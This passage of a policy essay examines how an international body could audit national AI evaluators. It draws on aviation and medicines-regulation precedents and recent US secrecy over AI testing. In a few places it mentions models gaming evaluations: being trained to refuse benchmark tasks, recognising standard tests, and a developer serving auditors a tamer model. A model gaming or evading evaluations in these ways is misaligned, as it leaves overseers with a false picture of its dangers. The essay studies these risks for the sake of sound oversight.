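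| Test questions and practice servers | Whether the test measures the risk | Spoil the test, or spread hazardous knowledge |
| Transcripts | Whether tools broke or the model refused | Give away working attacks or biological instructions |
| The unreleased model, through the developer's servers | Whether more effort would raise the score | Tell a rival company or country what the model can do, and help it train an imitation |
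| The model's weights | The exact version, and what retraining can draw out | Let a thief run the model without safeguards |

An auditor who reviews documents doesn't need the model, but does need the transcripts to find broken tools. An observer at a witnessed test sees the questions, the transcripts and the staff's arguments about them within a few days, so a government can't easily limit what they learn. An auditor who repeats the evaluator's protocol needs both the questions and the model, but one who runs a stronger protocol can write their own questions.

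A blind proficiency test reveals the least about the evaluator's methods. The evaluator can test the auditor's model with classified questions and share only its verdict, which the auditor compares with the known answer. But if the evaluator misses the danger, the auditor won't learn why.

Leaked tasks can distort a score in either direction. If solutions to eight of the forty practice servers end up in a model's training data, the model can reach the 20% threshold without being able to hack anything else. A developer that gets hold of the servers could also train its model to refuse those exact tasks, which would lower the score but leave the model just as useful to a criminal.

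An evaluator can replace spoiled hacking tasks, but it can't undo a leak of hazardous knowledge. For example, a virology question that tests whether a model knows the crucial step may also reveal which step that is.

### The national firewall

Trager and colleagues want national regulators to act as a firewall between the leading firms and the international body. Without one, the body's staff could learn a firm's algorithms, data preparation methods and important training settings, either through their duties or by accident. The body's computers might also store information that a spy or hacker could copy.

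Limiting the number of readers reduces the risk of a leak. If each person who can read a file has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with five readers and nearly 40% with fifty. An international auditor would also hold many countries' files, so a single break-in could expose them all.

This argument applies mainly to training secrets, which an auditor of national testing mostly doesn't need. A transcript of a model trying to break into a server shows how the model attacks, but doesn't contain the algorithm that trained it. A government could withhold the training secrets and still show the auditor its transcripts. Some risk would remain, because a rival could use a large collection of transcripts from a strong model to improve its own model.

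Trager and colleagues accept that an international body could set some standards, such as a test of whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, without learning frontier secrets. Others, such as a licensing threshold based on training computation, are harder to set this way. The threshold becomes outdated when developers find more efficient algorithms, and a company that had made training ten times more efficient would not want an international regulator to know. A regulator can partly get around this by estimating efficiency from the computation used to train a model and the model's scores, without seeing the algorithm.

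But the firewall also hides flaws in the tests. If an evaluator gave a model only one attempt per server and left this out of its summary, the evidence would be behind the firewall, in the same files as the secrets. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Blix compared the agency's inspections to a lift company's. If a sign said that the owner of the house had inspected the lift, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

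### Secret testing in the United States

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model above the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whose early use is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

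Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer may therefore never learn how its own model scored. It adds that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, although most of the system is voluntary.

The order's stated aims are to promote innovation without burdensome regulation and to protect American systems and intellectual property from adversaries. It gives no specific reason for classifying the benchmark. One possible reason is that the tasks may use unpatched software flaws. Another is that a developer that knew the threshold could train its model to score just below it.

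The Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA director's double role as standard-setter and judge. This overlap is a little less stark in the text of the order, which has three agencies develop the benchmark together and the director consult other officials before deciding. But everyone involved works for the same administration. If the director moved the threshold to half the servers after seeing a favoured model break into 45% of them, no outsider could tell.

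The administration has also kept the voluntary framework for developers secret since completing it in August. By early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and that it could not release any part of them separately. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

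Officials cited three exemptions to withhold those seven pages. One covers classified information, another information protected by other laws, and the third mostly legal advice and internal deliberation. Only the first is necessarily about national security, so an auditor should ask for reasons page by page. Instructions on how a company can take part, for example, are unlikely to help a hacker.

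The civilian testing center has also become less open. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports, according to ABC News.

### The request about British testing

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays two reasons that a senior official gave Politico: the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

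The security reason is sensible up to a point, because a model that can find flaws in American software is more dangerous until somebody repairs them. Britain might lose little by waiting two weeks, but even a short delay can mean that a pre-release test happens after release. Kelly notes that both companies had launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's report.

Nationality also seems to have mattered independently of security. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, an allied government's testing body, while making it available to "a set of U.S. organizations". President Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). He would probably put an international auditor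 in that category.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had soon reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, but neither the White House nor the two companies had commented. The reversal is good news for British testing, although another official could block access again. An auditor who relied on AISI to check American evaluations could have lacked evidence for reasons unrelated to either country's competence.

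A day later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the American center to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and to the national cyber director, whose office had made the request about Britain. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Better coordination may well help the center get its warnings heard, but after the move, an auditor who wanted to interview those officials might need permission from an office that had recently restricted an ally's testing.

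### Ways to audit a secret test

A government could give the auditor's staff security clearances, which let them read classified material after a background check. But the government would choose whom to clear, and would most readily clear its own citizens.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a domestic version of this remedy. Research centers funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decisions.

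These centers could catch technical mistakes, and their independence from developers is valuable. They would be less independent of the government because they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their approval would give a foreign ministry a second opinion, but one that also came from the United States.

If the material is sensitive but not classified, an auditor can avoid some of the trouble over clearances by reading it in a secure room on the evaluator's premises, without a phone and without taking copies. A long hacking evaluation can produce billions of tokens of transcripts, though, so the auditor would have to search them with software on the evaluator's computers and trust that none were missing. If the evaluator also inspected the auditor's notes on the way out, it could remove unwelcome findings.

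To prevent this, the two sides could agree before the visit on a short list of facts that the auditor may always take away, such as the number of attempts and the share of failed runs in which a tool broke. An auditor could identify many gross failures from these facts, and a hacker would learn very little from them.

Audits within an alliance might begin sooner than global ones. Trager and colleagues expect friendly countries to share more information with each other, and to trust each other's judgement where they can't share it. That trust would speed up an agreement but is a poor basis for an audit, since an auditor has to find out whether the judgement deserves trust. Countries outside the alliance would also have less reason to accept the alliance's verdicts; a Chinese ministry, for example, is unlikely to be reassured by British approval of an American test. Even close allies can lose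 access to each other's models, as the September request showed.

Evaluators could publish tests they no longer use. AI tests become obsolete quickly, so publishing them after a year might do little harm, and outsiders could then check whether the questions were sensible and the software worked. Evaluators should commit to a publication date in advance so that they can't publish only their best tests. They would have to withhold dangerous biology questions and hacking tasks based on unpatched flaws, and outsiders would learn of a mistake only after the government had acted on the result.

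Partial disclosure can still reveal faults. If eight of the forty practice servers are faulty and the auditor opens ten at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is faulty is about 92%. The evaluator could keep the other thirty secret.

If a model's weights are valuable, the auditor could run its test remotely, sending questions and receiving answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Outside evaluators already access many unreleased models in a similar way, so governments and developers would mainly have to agree to give one more tester access.

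In a remote rerun, the developer can see the auditor's questions as they arrive, so a dishonest developer might recognise them and serve a tamer version of the model. The auditor could reduce this risk by using each question only once and sending its requests through the national evaluator's account, mixed with ordinary requests.

A classified benchmark needs a different arrangement because the questions themselves are secret. The auditor could ask the evaluator to repeat its test on its own machines, with ten attempts per server instead of one, and release only the two scores. A large difference would show that the evaluator put too little effort into the original test. But someone the auditor trusts would have to watch the rerun, because otherwise the evaluator could make up the second score.

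The IAEA offers a precedent for receiving secrets from governments. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency decided to consider material from national intelligence services while keeping its ability to verify that material independently. Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and only a few could see the intelligence. The agency also punished breaches of confidentiality and tightened its security. Governments could brief the director general and a few chosen staff in private. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that these protections led states to share more, in work cited by Trager and colleagues, who include Carnegie.

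The IAEA's procedures would help an AI auditor, but the incentives are different. Governments that gave the agency intelligence were usually exposing another country's activities and wanted something done about them, whereas an AI auditor would be asking a government to expose weaknesses in its own testing. Trager and colleagues also note that the major powers all want to keep nuclear weapons from other states, while their interests diverge more on AI. They expect countries with the most advanced AI to refuse to share sometimes, even with these protections.

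The precedent fits better when one country has evidence about another. Suppose American testers find that a Chinese model can carry out an attack that China's evaluator missed. They could brief the auditor privately without revealing their classified methods. Since a rival has reason to exaggerate, the auditor should run its own tests on the model before drawing any conclusion about the Chinese evaluator.

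### When a government refuses access

An evaluator's refusal to give an auditor access is only weak evidence of bad testing if sound evaluators often refuse too. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 national evaluators are weak, and that weak ones refuse 60% of the time and sound ones 30%. Then 36 evaluators will refuse, of which 12 are weak and 24 are sound. An evaluator that refuses therefore has a one in three chance of being weak, up from one in five before it refused. An auditor should become more suspicious after a refusal, but shouldn't treat it as an admission of bad testing.

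If a government classifies every hacking test before anyone knows the results, weak and sound evaluators will refuse auditors access equally often, so an auditor can't infer anything about quality from a refusal. The American benchmark is close to this case, because the order classified it in advance. An auditor has more reason to be suspicious if a government shares its files on eleven models but withholds those on a twelfth.

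The auditor shouldn't give credit for work it hasn't seen. The Financial Action Task Force has a similar rule, which puts the burden of proof on the country. Without such a rule, weak evaluators would have a good reason to classify everything. If a government withholds its hacking tests but shares its biology tests, the auditor can judge the biology tests normally and report that the country has not shown its hacking tests to be competent. It should also publish the refusal and the reason given. If the reason is temporary, such as needing time to repair American systems, the auditor should ask again once that time has passed.

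An auditor who is refused access can learn more about the reason by offering a less intrusive check. A government worried about leaks can withhold its test questions and still reveal how many attempts it allowed the model, or accept a blind test that exposes none of its methods. If it refuses those as well, security is a much less convincing explanation.

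## Turning audit findings into a verdict

Suppose a government does let the auditor in, and after some months the auditor has read the evaluator's files, interviewed its staff, watched one evaluation and rerun four others. The states that rely on the audit want a short answer about whether they can trust this country's tests.

The auditor has to interpret the checks together to reach a verdict, because the meaning of one result depends on the others. For example, failed reruns suggest a lack of skill if the team also struggled in interviews, but they suggest pressure or a motive if the team did very well in a witnessed test. Marking each check separately and adding up the marks would give the skilful team the better grade, although its results are no more reliable and its problem is probably harder to fix.

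### Averages and minimums

An AI audit that used ICAO's percentage score might have 100 questions, 15 of them about how the evaluator ran its tests and the rest about laws, budgets, staff and records. A country could fail all 15 and still score 85%.

The number of questions on a subject determines its weight, whether or not anyone intended that. ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts*, from a review of the audit programme, counts 8 questions on handling amendments to ICAO's rules, 8 on notifying differences from them and 13 on granting exemptions, with some repetition. The experts suggested cutting the total number of questions by 10% to 20%.

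Giving testing more weight helps, but any average still lets a country make up for poor testing with good laws. Here are three invented countries, with equal weight on each of four elements:

| Country | Laws | Staff | Records | Testing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the pass mark is an average of 70, countries A, B and C all pass. Country A has excellent laws and tidy records, but its evaluator gives the model only one attempt at each practice server and never reads the transcripts. Requiring at least 60 on each element would fail A and pass B, whose laws and records are mediocre but whose evaluator tests models well. Neither rule would fail country C if its evaluator did good work all year and then passed one model that had broken into half of the practice servers. The auditor therefore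 also needs a rule that lets a single failure this serious override the score.

Setting minimums also means that some good evaluators will fail. If a good evaluator has a 95% chance of meeting each of eight minimums, and the results are independent, it will meet all eight only about 66% of the time. The auditor should therefore recheck a failed element before publishing a verdict.

The World Health Organization uses its benchmarking tool to grade medicines regulators by four "maturity levels" instead of by percentage (WHO, 2026). At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 3, the system is stable and works well, and at level 4 it is advanced and keeps improving. WHO accepts that some poor countries can't realistically reach level 3 in every function, and advises them to rely heavily on more advanced regulators.

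A regulator can also seek a place on WHO's list of recognised authorities. WHO's *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities* describes a separate evaluation for each regulatory function. An auditor of AI evaluations could similarly judge a country's tests separately for each risk, and recognise its hacking tests, for example, but not its biology tests. Separate verdicts would be more useful to a foreign ministry than one grade for the whole country.

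### An alarm that overrides the score

ICAO raises a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a company or person keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Singh's slides from ICAO's Asia-Pacific office, *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, give the timetable. A committee confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days, and the state then has 15 days to respond. If its response is inadequate, ICAO tells the other member states. If the concern is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO tells the public.

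A review of laws would miss most of the cases in the slides. One state required a flight check of its radio navigation aids at least once or twice a year, depending on the type, but two of its airports had not calibrated theirs since 2019. Another state's safety staff repeatedly warned that checks were overdue, but the state left the equipment in service.

A country can score well in areas where auditors have raised serious concerns, as India did in 2012. ICAO audited the country that December and raised two significant safety concerns, in aircraft operations and airworthiness, according to *Safety Standards in Civil Aviation* (2014), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. For the end of that month, the aviation ministry reported scores of 87.7% for operations and 91.1% for airworthiness, India's third-highest and highest across eight areas. These scores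 may not have included the new findings, in which case they were out of date when the ministry later quoted them.

The audit prompted the FAA to reassess India (AINonline, *US Downgrades India's Safety Oversight Rating*, 2014). In January 2014 the FAA moved the country to its lower category, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India's aviation minister called the downgrade surprising. His ministry pointed to India's overall ICAO score of 79%, against a global average of 61%, and said the country lagged only "marginally" in organisation, where it scored 57.1% (domain-b, *US to help India get back Category 1 aviation safety rating*, 2014).

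The organisation of India's aviation regulator was a serious weakness, though. Pillsbury's *India's Aviation Safety Rating Downgrade* reports that several inspectors' posts had stayed vacant since an earlier warning in 2009, and that the regulator had borrowed inspectors from the airlines it was inspecting. An AI auditor that publishes an average should expect governments to quote it in much the same way, which is a good reason not to publish one.

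Resolving a concern shows only that a country has dealt with that specific problem. ICAO's team confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved both concerns, but the FAA recorded 31 findings the next month. India eventually regained the higher category. According to the US Department of Transportation, that category means a country's regulator complies with ICAO standards.

A state can also prevent an alarm without improving. The experts who reviewed ICAO's programme found that some states responded to a warning by revoking the affected companies' approvals. This removed the immediate danger but left the regulator as weak as before, so the experts wanted ICAO to monitor such states more closely. An AI evaluator could similarly withdraw its approval of one model and still test the next one badly.

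An audit that raises no serious concerns is weak evidence of good oversight. The Air Current reported that ICAO's 2024 audit of the FAA raised no significant safety concerns while lawmakers and safety professionals were criticising the agency's oversight of Boeing.

For AI, the auditor could raise an alarm when an evaluator has passed a model that doesn't meet the stated requirements and that people are using or will soon use. ICAO's timetable would be too slow, since it allows a month before other states hear of a problem, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The auditor could instead warn other states confidentially within a day or two and mark the warning as unconfirmed. It wouldn't need to know whether the evaluator was lenient, unskilled or unlucky, because the model is equally dangerous in each case.

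### Updating on each result

To judge the evaluator itself, the auditor can start with a rough probability that it is lenient and revise it after each check. In this example, the starting probability is 20%. Lenient evaluators pass document review 90% of the time, compared with 95% for sound ones. A rerun finds no problems for 30% of lenient evaluators and 90% of sound ones. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI testing.

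The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary evaluators:

| Stage | Lenient | Sound | Share that is lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After passing document review | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| After a clean rerun as well | 54 | 684 | 7% |

Passing document review barely changes the probability that an evaluator is lenient, because lenient evaluators pass almost as often as sound ones. Nearly all of the change comes from the clean rerun. If the rerun fails instead, 126 lenient evaluators and 76 sound ones remain, so the chance of leniency is about 62%. That justifies a closer look but not a public accusation, since more than a third of the evaluators in this position are sound.

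Multiplying the percentages in this way assumes that the checks are independent among lenient evaluators and among sound ones. For example, lenient evaluators that pass document review must be no more likely than other lenient evaluators to get a clean rerun. But an evaluator clever enough to produce a flawless file may also be clever enough to choose a test that will pass a rerun.

In this example, it matters little whether document review and the rerun are independent, because almost every evaluator passes document review. As long as 30% of all lenient evaluators and 90% of all sound ones get clean reruns, the final chance of leniency stays between about 5% and 8%, however the two checks are related. Independence matters much more when the auditor repeats a check. A second clean rerun would cut the chance of leniency from 7% to under 3% if it were independent of the first. If it uses the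 same servers and software and just reproduces the first result, the chance stays at 7%, however many times the auditor repeats it.

The result also depends on the starting figure. An auditor who started with a 50% probability of leniency would end at about 24% after the same two results. Rival governments will never agree on a starting figure for each other's evaluators, so the auditor should publish the strength of its evidence and let each government apply it to its own starting figure. Here, the auditor would report that the two results together cut the odds of leniency to about a third of their starting value.

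### How sure the auditor is

Auditors should also state in the verdict how thoroughly they investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies. A level describes the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor can conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
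|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly through the developer's servers | Dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to key systems | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
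| AAL-3, high | Years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independently chosen teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with enough investment, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

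The lower levels could apply to national evaluators with few changes. AAL-1 would be too weak, because the auditor would take most of the evaluator's statements at face value and could miss a test protocol that used too little elicitation. AAL-2 looks like the sensible target. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of evaluations, interview staff, and check that the tested model is the one released to the public. They could catch a team that ran a test five times and reported only the lowest score.

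AAL-3 is harder to apply to a government because the auditor's power to examine any decision would have to cover a minister's messages to the testers, and few governments would agree to that. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. Brundage and colleagues expect it to need governments' help with enforcement and with access to secret information, and perhaps auditors from several countries. But a government whose own tests are being audited would control that access and have a reason to withhold it.

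Brundage and colleagues also want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. A national verdict could lapse after a year, or sooner if the evaluator loses half its staff. This would stop other countries from relying on a ten-year-old score, as they could when the FAA approved the 737 MAX. ICAO's experts suggested supplementing audits with cheap visits of one or two days to recheck a few questions that a country had previously satisfied.

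In a useful verdict, the auditor might then say with moderate assurance that a country's hacking tests are competent, and that this finding is valid until next December. The auditor would also say that they have reached no conclusion about the country's biology tests.

### Errors that every check shares

A flawed evaluation can pass all four checks if the auditor has the same blind spots as the evaluator. Shared blind spots are quite likely, because both would recruit from the same few hundred people, read the same guidance and use much of the same software. For instance, a model that recognises a standard test can mislead them both.

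In the example with 1,000 evaluators, suppose the auditor's rerun has the same weakness as the lenient evaluators' tests. Lenient evaluators then get a clean rerun 90% of the time, just like sound ones, so a clean rerun leaves the chance of leniency at 19% instead of lowering it to 7%. The auditor wouldn't know about the weakness, so it would still report 7%.

Agreement between the teams can also make bad testing look thorough. Suppose the evaluator and the auditor each find ten dangerous abilities in a model, and nine are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 ÷ 9, or about 11, so between them they have found nearly all of them. But if both used the same prompts, their lists would overlap just as much even if the model had thirty dangerous abilities.

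For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues call for several teams with "no shared dependencies". An AI auditor could approximate this by letting professional hackers who have never used the institutes' software attack one model each year in any way they like. Their result would be hard to compare with the evaluator's score. But if they quickly got the model to do something that both official teams had missed, the auditor would know that its own methods needed improvement.

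### Pressure on the auditor

The auditor can also be lenient, because an international body generally depends on its member states for money, staff and access, much as a national institute depends on developers. WHO calls itself "a secretariat to Member States", and its manual lists the US Food and Drug Administration, a national medicines regulator, among its donors.

A superseded edition of ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* shows several ways a state could apply pressure. ICAO could audit a state only after the state had signed an agreement, and the state could ask to postpone the audit for compelling reasons. Some auditors were on loan from member states. After each visit, the state filled in a feedback form on how the audit had gone. A state could also request an extra audit at its own expense and decide what that audit covered.

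These arrangements don't show that states have softened ICAO's findings, and some have innocent purposes, such as bringing in auditors with current expertise. The manual also contained protections. ICAO would tell all other members if a state refused to sign the agreement, and audit teams had to report disagreements with the state that they couldn't resolve. But ICAO still postponed ten audits and other activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024, despite its efforts to discourage such requests.

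The pressure would probably grow with the stakes. ICAO's experts noted that a country's score can have economic implications, and India's airlines lost the right to expand on American routes after the FAA's verdict. A country that failed an AI audit could lose access to chips or export markets under the scheme that Trager and colleagues propose. FATF's criticism of the United States shows that a body of this kind can sometimes stand up to a powerful member.

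Even moderate pressure on the auditor would make the audit much less informative. If the auditor reported half of all failed reruns as clean, a clean report in the example would leave a 14% chance of leniency, about twice the figure for an honest auditor. The auditor could send a hash of each rerun's result to several member states before discussing the result with the country concerned, so that they would notice if it later changed the result. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would also have an oversight body receive the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself. For an international auditor, member states could choose that body's inspectors by lot, so that no government could count on a friendly inspector.

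### Learning from incidents

Events after release provide a check that doesn't depend on the auditor's methods. Apollo Research's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem* recommends that governments require AI companies to report incidents and harms, and use the data to "evaluate the evaluators". After a model caused harm, somebody would review how well the earlier evaluations had worked. The investigations after the 737 MAX crashes did this for the FAA, and uncovered far more about its work on that aircraft than ICAO's score had.

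Disasters are too rare to provide this feedback quickly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if a lenient evaluator approved it, and a 0.2% chance if a sound one did. If a country approves twelve models a year and has no disasters for five years, an initial 20% chance that its evaluator is lenient falls only to about 13%. The country would need about 137 approvals without a disaster, or more than eleven years, to get as much reassurance as it would from the single clean rerun in the earlier example. By then, the evaluator would have different staff and would be testing very different models.

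A disaster is much more informative. If an approved model caused one, the chance that the evaluator was lenient would rise from 20% to about 56%, considering that case alone. That leaves a 44% chance that the evaluator was sound and unlucky, so the auditor should reopen the file before blaming anyone. People who know that a model caused harm will easily find mistakes in its evaluation, so the auditor could give reviewers five old files without telling them which model caused the harm, and see whether they single out the right one. This works only if the incident hasn't made the model famous.

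Smaller failures would provide faster feedback. After an evaluator reports that a model can't do something dangerous, outside researchers may show within weeks that it can. The auditor could count how many of each evaluator's findings outsiders overturn within a year. It would have to allow for the closer scrutiny outsiders give popular models, and for findings too vague to disprove.

All of this requires the auditor to keep good records for a long time. ICAO's older manual required ICAO to keep supporting documents for at least five years, which may be too short if disasters are rare. The auditor would also need developers to preserve the exact model versions that evaluators tested, because nobody can rerun a test on a deleted model.
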